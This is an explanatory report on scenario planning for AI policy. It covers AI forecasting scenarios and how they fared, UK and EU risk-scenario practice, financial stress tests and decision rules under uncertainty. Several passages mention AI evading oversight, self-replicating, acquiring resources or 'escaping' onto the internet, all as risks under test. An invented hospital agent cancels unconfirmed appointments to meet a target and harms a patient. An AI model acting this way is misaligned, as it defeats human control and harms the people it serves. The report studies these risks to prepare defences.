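The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side has the means to destroy the other's computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but the later events are its predictions of what would happen if they did. *AI 2040* compares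 Plan A with four alternatives, B, C, D and S, the main ways the United States might respond.

The team argues that policy should be written this way because most proposals look better in summary than in detail. An advocate who tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal succeeds will often find a missing step or an unpleasant side effect. The team calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and suspects it is rare because advocates have little to gain from exposing problems in their own proposals.

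The benefits agency could use this kind of scrutiny. Its payoff table gives full automation one value for the whole Open Frontier scenario, although the outcome depends heavily on whether a new type of fraud appears before or after the experienced caseworkers leave. To write a dated story, officials would have to specify when the last of these caseworkers leaves, when the fraud begins, and how long it takes to train replacements. They might find that the plan can withstand an attack in 2027 but not the same attack in 2029.

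A detailed story also lets outsiders find what its writers missed. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040*, a reader named Csaba Tóth praised its detail but objected to its politics. He asked why the US government would not simply take over the AI companies, given that the public feared AI and disliked the companies. He could find no version of the future in which it did. The objection is serious because Tóth doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership of the companies. The British scenarios come closer to covering this possibility. In Take-Off, the leading companies have joined a partnership with the US government, and one outlook for the 2030s mentions nationalization. However, the British set lacks the agreed slowdown that *AI 2040* works through.

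### Does the detail mislead?

One obvious objection to a detailed story is that readers will overestimate its likelihood. Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true, but details also make the story easier to imagine, and psychology experiments have shown that people confuse ease of imagining with probability. A story with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, has about a 12% chance of coming true. Some critics dismiss the exercise entirely. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), University of Washington professor Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", and AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

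*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about extinction from AI, explains why the AI 2027 scenario is unrealistically smooth. Real history is full of shocks, such as wars, scandals and sudden laws, but the scenario includes few of them because any particular shock is unlikely and would make the story less probable. Leaving them out also makes the scenario early, because shocks can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. The essay therefore puts the single likeliest story at the end of 2027 but the median outcome around 2030 or 2031. A reader who takes the likeliest story as the expected date would be wrong by three years or more, even if the story is exactly what its writers intended.

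Readers did make this mistake. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the story "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

They defend the detail by arguing that vague claims about the future are hard to check or dispute. They acknowledged from the start that they were describing one of many possible futures, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Scott Alexander, a member of the team, as saying they wanted something concrete enough for people to reject it and write their own. Lunt did so because he thought their predictions were "way off". Kokotajlo also distinguishes this kind of writing from ordinary fiction. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun about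 a group exercise in which some people wrote about a character's day in 2035, while he and others wrote a timeline with dates.

The team could also point to a track record, since Kokotajlo had published a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, some four years before *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". This is modest evidence, because it is one success described by a colleague, and people are more likely to remember the stories that came true.

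The defence works well for readers who come back to check the dates, but less well for an official who reads the story once and remembers the extinction. Presenting five incompatible futures gives that official some protection, because it is difficult to believe them all.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and finds that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

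| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. Averaging by category was reasonable, since the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

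The grading allowed the team to correct its timeline, which would not have been possible if the scenario had no dates or probabilities. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than falling within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

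Outsiders came to similar conclusions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, published in spring 2026, follows 53 predictions and lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The headline figure of 51% includes them in the total, so it understates how well the settled predictions had done. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the team's models before the scenario was published, expected slower progress and found the story farfetched. A year later, its forecasters thought many specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

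By November 2026, one important measure was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This outside estimate had led the team to shorten its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. In the earlier grading, the team had marked a closely related measure, the boost that AI gives to software research, as behind schedule. The new estimate is loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the change within a year is a reason not to treat "65% of the pace" as fixed.

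Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* found the story largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data-centre spending, and AI's coding and hacking abilities, but badly wrong on social, economic and regulatory developments. These errors matter for planning. A benefits agency, for example, needs to know what happens to jobs, courts and public attitudes at least as much as how well AI can code.

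### What the British government revised

Nobody can grade the British scenarios in the same way, because the Office gave them no probabilities and expects the real future to combine elements of several. But it did publish a table of what it changed between the 2023 and 2026 sets.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access raised from 1; adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
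| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Replaced by Augmented Growth | New scenario; old themes moved to Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Security lowered from 4 to 1; cooperation from 2 to 1 |

(The Office's table gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, while the scenario itself has a 3.)

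Some of these changes corrected the original reasoning and had little to do with events. The Office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI could hardly displace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it. The experts who checked the 2023 combinations had accepted lower adoption alongside large-scale displacement.

Other changes reflect AI's progress. The Office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Open Frontier's capability score is lower because the scale is relative to the present and the Office now uses this scenario to represent a slowdown. The lower score does not mean that the Office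 expects weaker AI than before.

### When events overtake the lowest case

The 2026 set may already need the same kind of revision. In June 2026, the Office described the lowest capability level for 2030 as one where AI systems "support scientific discoveries but cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of earlier predictions, reports that by mid-2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and that formal proof checkers had verified them.

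On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. On November 21, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

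The proof is a breakthrough, but it doesn't settle whether AI can drive one "autonomously". Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The lowest level is consistent with this case if read strictly, but the rest of its description is much harder to defend. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 remains limited at producing novel insights, and the Office lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory. In mathematics, at least, AI in November 2026 already looked closer to the middle level than to the lowest.

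The Office's rule makes the problem worse, because a score of 1 is supposed to mean AI substantially more capable than today's. If today's AI can do much of the work on a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years, a substantially better system would do more than support discoveries. The Office therefore has to change either the description or the rule.

This conclusion applies to only part of the scale. The lowest level also describes AI that struggles with long, open-ended tasks, is not fully reliable, and cannot learn continuously once deployed. A mathematical proof reveals little about these limits, because a computer can check every step. The Office had warned that progress in mathematics and coding might not extend to work such as forming hypotheses or designing experiments, where checking is harder.

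Recent evidence also counts against CFG's slow case, Plateau, in which a shortage of data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found in October that the four main sources of progress he had identified in early 2025, including training on more data and letting models reason for longer, were all still working. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly AI company leaders, and only slightly. When forecasters share a bias towards slow progress, scenario builders who consult the same experts are likely to set their lowest case too low.

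Both of the slow British scenarios have AI progress slowing after 2028, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules that out. But a slowdown would now start from a higher level. Scenario builders can raise the starting point and keep the slowdown. A planner who discards the whole scenario may lose something valuable.

In the benefits agency's payoff table, letting AI agents decide every claim did badly only in Open Frontier. If the agency dropped that scenario because the AI in it now looked too weak, full automation would become the best strategy in every remaining scenario. But the main danger in Open Frontier came from fraudsters with cheap, powerful, unguarded models, who could do even more damage if those models were better.

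When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for health and care, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This avoided relying on a low-capability scenario that events might overtake, but it also removed the only scenario with wide-open access to AI and the only one in which people grant AI little autonomy. The department could recover both by raising the capability scores of Open Frontier and Slow Burn to 3 and leaving their other scores unchanged. The revised Slow Burn would also add a missing future, in which AI is highly capable but hospitals, courts and the public are slow to accept it.

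## How are scenarios used to assess one AI system before and after deployment?

To assess a particular AI system, assessors write risk scenarios, each of which traces one way the system could cause harm, from the first cause to the person who suffers. These are narrower than the British and European scenarios, which describe a whole society in 2030. For example, they can help a hospital that is about to let an AI agent manage its appointments work out how the agent could harm patients and whether its safeguards would prevent that.

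### A chain from cause to harm

Suppose the agent books, moves and cancels outpatient visits by text message, and managers have told it to reduce missed appointments. Patients who don't confirm a visit often miss it, so the agent starts cancelling any visit the patient hasn't confirmed within 48 hours. One patient, who needs a follow-up after a worrying scan, has changed her phone number and never sees the message. A clerk is supposed to check every cancellation, but there are 300 a day and he approves them in batches, so her visit is cancelled and she sees a specialist six weeks late.

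Each link in this invented chain gives the hospital something to check before launch and something to watch afterwards.

| Link | In this scenario | Check before launch | Watch after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | The agent treats silence as a reason to cancel | Run it on invented patients who never reply | Share of cancellations with no reply from the patient |
| Who acts | Managers push for fewer missed visits; a patient changes her number | Ask staff what else the target might encourage | Messages that fail to arrive |
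| Safeguard that fails | The clerk approves cancellations in batches | Plant wrongful cancellations and count how many he catches | Time he spends on each one |
| Who suffers | Patients who are hard to reach by phone | Compare patients with and without a working number | Cancellations by age and language |
| How badly | A six-week delay, dangerous for a few | Ask doctors which delays are dangerous | Urgent patients with no visit booked |

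A general warning that "the agent may make mistakes" would not suggest any of these checks. The hospital can also prevent the harm by blocking any one of the steps that lead to it, for example by forbidding the agent to cancel urgent visits.

A second scenario can show whether a safeguard works against more than one kind of failure. If the hospital's calendar stops updating, the agent might book 40 patients into a closed clinic. The clerk wouldn't notice, because he looks only at cancellations. A daily search for urgent patients who have not been seen would help in both scenarios. This is robustness analysis on a small scale, with safeguards as the strategies being compared.

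### From a proposal to a European commitment

Koessler and Schuett (2023) proposed early on that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use scenario analysis to assess catastrophic risks (*Risk assessment at AGI companies*). They selected ten techniques, including scenario analysis, from more than 100 found in a leading risk standard and in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. A company would build a few futures from driving forces in the usual way, then discuss the risks each would create and prepare responses. They recommended covering periods from a few months to several years and rehearsing emergencies, such as a leaked model or one that "escapes" onto the internet.

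Two of their other techniques fill gaps in a scenario. In the fishbone method, analysts start from an unwanted event and repeatedly ask why it might occur. If the hospital started from "an urgent patient has no appointment", it might find a cause that the first scenario missed, such as a referral letter the agent could not read. A bow tie diagram shows an event's causes and consequences, along with the controls that prevent it and those that limit the damage. The hospital's diagram would show that the clerk can prevent a wrongful cancellation, but that nobody checks for the ones he misses.

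Koessler and Schuett found little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true. They also found no guidance on how to choose the driving forces, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

Two years later, scenarios became part of European regulation through the final *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

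A developer that signs the Code first identifies a model's "systemic risks", which are roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. It must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the developer then writes "appropriate" scenarios in which the risk might materialize. It uses them to model the pathways to harm, estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Developers use scenarios under the Code to help estimate probabilities, unlike the British scenarios for 2030.

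The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer. Its glossary defines "appropriate" by what the assessment needs, so a single vague paragraph on cyberattacks should not be enough, but a regulator would have to argue that it falls short. The Code is more precise about the report that the developer must give the EU's AI Office before release, which must justify accepting the risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions resembles RAND's search for the conditions that would make a water agency's plan fail.

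The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other firms build with them. The developer of the model inside the hospital's agent should consider how customers might foreseeably use the model, but the chapter does not require the hospital or its supplier to write any scenarios. Cancelled appointments at one hospital also would not count as a systemic risk.

The Code adopts only the narrower part of what Koessler and Schuett proposed. They wanted companies to start with their surroundings, including competition, regulation and relations between the United States and China, whereas the Code's scenarios start with the model. A developer could write all its required scenarios without considering a price war, even though one that led it to cut its testing would increase every risk on the list.

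### What developers show

Some developers were testing for specific dangers before the Code existed. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 and Claude so it could check whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. The test is based on a scenario in which a model operates beyond its developer's control, and it checks one step in that scenario.

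The centre's evaluation team later became METR, which now publishes a template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires. For each risk, the template offers sample wording for the unacceptable level of risk, the scenarios, the evaluations and the safeguards. In the cyber section, for example, the risk is unacceptable if a model can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. The Code doesn't prescribe this wording, and companies can change it. A template like this makes small developers less likely to forget a step, but if many companies copy its scenarios, they could all miss the same risks.

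Outsiders will find it hard to check whether that has happened. The AI Office receives the full reports, but developers need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. A reader may learn which dangers a company tested for without seeing how the company thinks the harm would happen.

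### Scenarios from the people affected

If the result depends on who takes part, one remedy is to involve more kinds of people. The Code mentions interviews with lay people and community consultations, but only as optional ways to gather information.

In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked US residents to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters long, with a setting, characters and a plot that led to a good or bad impact. The writers then explained why the impact mattered to them. The researchers recruited 135 people and kept 106. They removed 15 off-topic stories, and 14 people withdrew after the researchers questioned whether they had used AI.

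| Impact in the story | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories | 5 stories |
| Undesirable | 40 stories | 26 stories |

Participants saw about as much good as harm for the individual user, but far more harm than good for society. Many harms were familiar, such as lost jobs, isolation and misinformation. Others appeared only once, including a falling birth rate as people withdrew into conversations with chatbots. White participants described undesirable impacts more often than other participants did (59% versus 44%), though the researchers call this result exploratory because the sample was small.

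Kieslich and colleagues argue that experts have biases and may overlook harms to particular groups, but their study cannot confirm this because they did not give experts the same task. There is better evidence of what a language model misses. An earlier study of generative AI in the news, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), also collected scenarios from a varied group of people and used them to list 50 types of harm under ten themes. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) then had GPT-4 write ten stories on each theme without seeing the list. GPT-4 missed at least one type of harm in nine of the ten themes. Under "well-being", nine of the ten stories were about mental harm and none was about physical harm.

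When the researchers named each type of harm in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote usable stories for 39 of the 50 types. It still failed on the others, including discrimination, accountability and freedom of expression. The researchers suspect that content moderation blocked the stories about discrimination. Newer models might do better, but the experiment is a good reason to collect harms from people first and then have the model elaborate on them.

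Barnett and colleagues also used the stories to assess Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency rules such as labelling AI-generated content. They gave GPT-4 the text of the article and told it to rewrite each story as if the rules were in force. They then had 234 people rate both versions. Average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. It fell significantly for harms to workers and to politics, but not for harms to social cohesion or security, which makes sense because labelling content does little to prevent hacking.

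However, GPT-4 determined how well the law worked in each story. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an AI label and all readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. Real readers may ignore both the label and the fact-checkers. The ratings therefore show how severe people find a future in which the law works as GPT-4 described. This is much weaker evidence of the law's effect than a trial of labels would provide. The researchers present the method as a first step before such trials.

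In a follow-up, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, compared whole packages of measures. Lay people had proposed the measures, an approach that *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) set out. For political manipulation alone there were 31 measures, which allow more than two billion combinations. A program searched for packages with a high score on

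F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in perceived harm when a language model rewrites the stories under that package, C is the cost, and D is how strongly lay people favour the measures. The weights α, β and γ show how much each matters to the policymaker. A model that the team had aligned with lay people's ratings judged the rewritten stories.

The program chose a few cheap, popular measures when the weights were equal, and many varied ones when reducing harm had the most weight. The choice of weights is political, and the method usefully makes that choice explicit. The inputs are less reliable than the formula makes them appear, because the researchers estimated the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement, and M measures perceived rather than actual harm.

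The hospital could copy the easiest part of this work by asking patients and receptionists to write down how the agent might fail. A receptionist may know that family members often share one phone, which an engineer could overlook.

### Stress tests in finance

Financial regulators already run formal stress tests. These test a bank or the financial system, and AI is part of what goes wrong in the scenario.

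In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee found that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Reuters reported in *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) that the committee urged them to start so that firms could prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened. In her April *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she wrote that the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios and working to include them in its cyber and operational tests. A joint group of authorities and firms had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

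By late November, the Bank had made a firm commitment on one of three dangers.

| Danger | Method | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI leads to cyber incidents and disrupted services | Operational resilience stress test | The Bank will include it in the 2027 test |
| Trading agents all react alike and deepen a crash | Simulations with foreign authorities | Research under way |
| AI companies' valuations fall | System-wide exercise on private markets | Part of the current scenario; exercise ends in 2027 |

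The first commitment appeared in the Bank's November stability report, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank and the other authorities also scheduled a December exercise on how they would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In a survey by the two regulators, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

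The commitment only partly addresses the committee's concerns, which were mainly about markets. The Bank also warned in November that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank was considering AI-related turmoil as a scenario for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided by October 21, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

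The operational test is also less strict than its name suggests. Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes it as exploratory, and firms take part voluntarily. The 2026 round, on the failure of a cloud provider, began in April, with published findings due in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the findings on advanced AI would be published in summer 2028, when the models in the scenario may be badly out of date.

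### Failures nobody imagined

Written scenarios cover only the failures someone thought of. An agent can pass every check in the hospital's table and still merge the records of two sisters who share a phone. The completed table may increase the risk if managers take it as proof that the agent is safe.

Developers and hospitals can reduce this problem by looking for surprises. The Code requires open-ended testing before release to find unexpected behaviour, then monitoring once the model is in use. After a serious incident, the developer must report the chain of events behind it, the people affected, the harm and any safeguards that failed. A risk scenario has nearly the same parts, so an assessor can easily turn a report into a new scenario. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. Developers must also record patterns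 in near misses.

New information can also lead developers to reconsider their original decision. They must update their risk report when an incident, a new capability or a new use seriously weakens the case for accepting the risk. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months. Setting thresholds in advance for such changes is a separate method.

Monitoring works best when failures are frequent, visible and small. Complaints would not reveal all of the hospital's failures, because patients who never hear about an appointment have no reason to complain when it disappears. The hospital would also have to search for missing visits. It could also borrow from the financial tests and rehearse three days without the agent. If staff can still find and treat the urgent patients, they are prepared for an outage even if nobody foresaw its cause.

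Learning from incidents is a much weaker defence against the catastrophic risks that the Code covers. Koessler and Schuett point out that such events have never happened and most likely "will not happen twice", although some of their causes might. Developers therefore have to learn from those causes, such as a model evading oversight during a test, and they may already have some examples. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026, the Bank of England noted that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

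## What makes a strategy robust?

Scenarios can show the benefits agency how each of its strategies might fail. To choose a strategy, the agency also needs a rule for weighing a failure in one scenario against a success in another. Decision theorists have proposed many such rules, and they can lead to different choices from the same payoff table.

Suppose the agency is deciding how fast to introduce its AI agents. It could deploy them fully next year, deploy them in stages with an audit before each expansion, or wait until 2030 and rely on caseworkers in the meantime. Its officials have written four scenarios. In "reliable and secure", the agents work as intended and attackers rarely succeed. In "misuse grows", fraudsters use AI to forge evidence. In "hidden failure at scale", the agents make the same mistake on thousands of claims before anyone notices. In "progress plateaus", new models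 are barely better than today's. The payoffs are invented for this example and measured in points of net benefit, which combine savings, speed and accuracy and subtract harm to claimants.

| Strategy | Reliable and secure | Misuse grows | Hidden failure at scale | Progress plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 100 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Deploy in stages | 70 | 55 | 40 | 45 |
| Wait | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

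In the formulas below, v(a, s) is the payoff of strategy a in scenario s.

### Dominance

The least controversial step is to remove any strategy that another weakly dominates. Strategy b weakly dominates strategy a if v(b, s) ≥ v(a, s) in every scenario and v(b, s) > v(a, s) in at least one. For example, the agency could reject staged deployment without audits, with values of 65, 50, 20 and 45 across the four scenarios, because the version with audits is at least as good in every scenario and better in most. The agency doesn't need to assign probabilities or decide how much risk to accept to do this.

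In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) report near-consensus on eliminating dominated strategies, but no consensus on how to choose among those that remain. This step doesn't settle the agency's choice, because each of its three strategies is the best in at least one scenario.

### Averages and worst cases

The simplest rule is to give every scenario the same weight and compare the averages, (1/n) Σ v(a, s), where n is the number of scenarios. Full deployment averages 55, staged deployment 52.5 and waiting 45, so the agency would deploy fully. The rule goes back to Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason", and Sinn (1980) defends it as the right response to complete ignorance of the probabilities.

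The result depends on how the officials divide the future into scenarios. If they split hidden failure into two scenarios, one for wrongful payments and one for wrongful refusals, with the same payoffs in each, the averages become 44, 50 and 45. The agency would then deploy in stages, even though it has learned nothing new about the agents.

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, needs no weights. The agency looks up the worst payoff of each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest:

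choose a to maximize minₛ v(a, s)

The worst payoffs are 0 for full deployment, 40 for stages and 45 for waiting, so the agency would wait. It would give up 25 points in the reliable scenario and 10 if misuse grows, to gain 5 if there is a hidden failure.

Losses that the agency cannot influence can also change which strategy maximin selects. Suppose a national wave of fraud would lower the agency's payoff in the misuse scenario by 60 points whatever it did. The payoffs there would fall to −10, −5 and −15. These would become the worst results for all three strategies, so the agency would switch from waiting to stages. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in British energy planning. A worst-case rule for deciding how many power stations to build could depend heavily on the cost of a hydrogen network for home heating,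 even though the number of power stations does not affect that cost.

### Regret

In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage objected that maximin was too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret instead. (Sinn also credits Niehans, who wrote in 1948.) The formula for regret, a strategy's shortfall from the best one available in the same scenario, is:

r(a, s) = maxᵦ v(b, s) − v(a, s), where b ranges over all the strategies

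The agency then chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Reliable and secure | Misuse grows | Hidden failure at scale | Progress plateaus | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Deploy in stages | 30 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Wait | 55 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 55 |

Under this rule, the agency would deploy in stages. The unavoidable fraud wave would not affect this choice, because it lowers every payoff in its scenario by the same 60 points and so leaves every regret unchanged.

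Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with three strategies and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimized the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimized the worst regret. Choosing the strategy with the lowest average cost in each problem, the best possible rule on this test, would give 0.325. Minimizing the worst regret therefore came close to the optimum, but the test assumes equally likely scenarios and includes no rare catastrophe.

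The regret table also treats a missed benefit of 30 points as being as bad as an avoidable harm of 30 points. Officials who think wrongly stopping someone's disability payments is worse than missing a saving of the same size need to include that judgement in the payoffs.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The agency picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the rest to the worst case:

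H(a) = α · maxₛ v(a, s) + (1 − α) · minₛ v(a, s)

If α is the weight on the best case, full deployment scores 100α, deployment in stages scores 40 + 30α, and waiting scores 45. The agency would wait if α were below 1/6, deploy in stages if it were between 1/6 and 4/7, and deploy fully if it were above 4/7.

According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz first characterized the rules that depend only on the best and worst cases in a 1951 discussion paper, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him tidy up the result. The main weakness of Hurwicz's rule is that it ignores every payoff between those two cases. Full deployment's payoffs of 50 and 70 could both fall to 1 without changing its score. The weight between the best and worst cases is also hard to justify. The documentation of the *rapid.robustness.metrics package*, a software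 library, lists a default of 0.5, which would lead the agency to deploy in stages.

### Good enough in most scenarios

Robust satisficing scores each strategy by how often it meets a minimum standard t:

N(a) = number of scenarios s in which v(a, s) ≥ t

Dividing by the total number of scenarios gives a share, known as Starr's domain criterion. The result can depend heavily on the standard.

| Minimum standard | Deploy fully | Deploy in stages | Wait |
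|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 45 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

At a standard of 40, staged deployment and waiting tie for first place and full deployment comes last. At 50, full deployment comes first and waiting comes last. Most of the reversal happens between 45 and 46, where waiting goes from meeting the standard in four scenarios to meeting it in none.

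A higher standard can therefore favour the bolder strategy. Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, similarly reject the idea that satisficing is inherently cautious. They suggest that American officials in the 1930s could have set the ambitious goal of cutting unemployment from 25% to 15% and then to 5% within two or three years. They also warn that more demanding goals can fail in more ways.

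Counting passes and failures hides how bad the failures are. At a standard of 50, full deployment's score of 0 in the hidden failure scenario counts the same as a 49. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) considers the simplification useful despite this drawback. In an example based on Boston's reservoirs, planners wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. They could then divide all future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", without estimating exactly how bad each dry climate would be.

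A standard is easiest to defend when it reflects a real limit. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, recommend satisficing for constraints such as a city's need not to run out of water, and regret where planners also worry about building expensive capacity they won't use. A legal duty to pay claimants on time would be a good basis for the agency's standard, but a round number such as 50 would not. Philosophers dispute whether satisficing is rational, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, consider several ways to formulate it.

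### Distance from a best estimate

Info-gap analysis also uses a minimum standard, but measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a strategy falls below it. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, set out this approach, which describes uncertainty by sets of possible futures instead of probabilities. The robustness of strategy a is

h*(a) = the largest h for which v(a, u) ≥ t in every future u within distance h of the best estimate

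Suppose the agency's best estimate is the reliable and secure scenario. A distance of 0 means the estimate is exactly right, a distance of 1 means one of the other scenarios has fully arrived, and payoffs change linearly in between. Payoffs fall below a standard of 50 soonest if conditions move towards hidden failure. At a distance h in that direction, full deployment is worth 100 − 100h, which reaches 50 at h = 0.5. Staged deployment is worth 70 − 30h, which stays at or above 50 until h is about 0.67. Waiting is worth less than 50 even if the estimate is correct.

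Under info-gap, the agency would therefore choose staged deployment, although full deployment meets the same standard in more scenarios. The choice depends just as much on the starting estimate. If the agency's best estimate were a plateau in progress, staged deployment would be worth only 45 and would miss the standard even at h = 0. Full deployment would meet it up to h = 0.29, so the agency would choose that instead.

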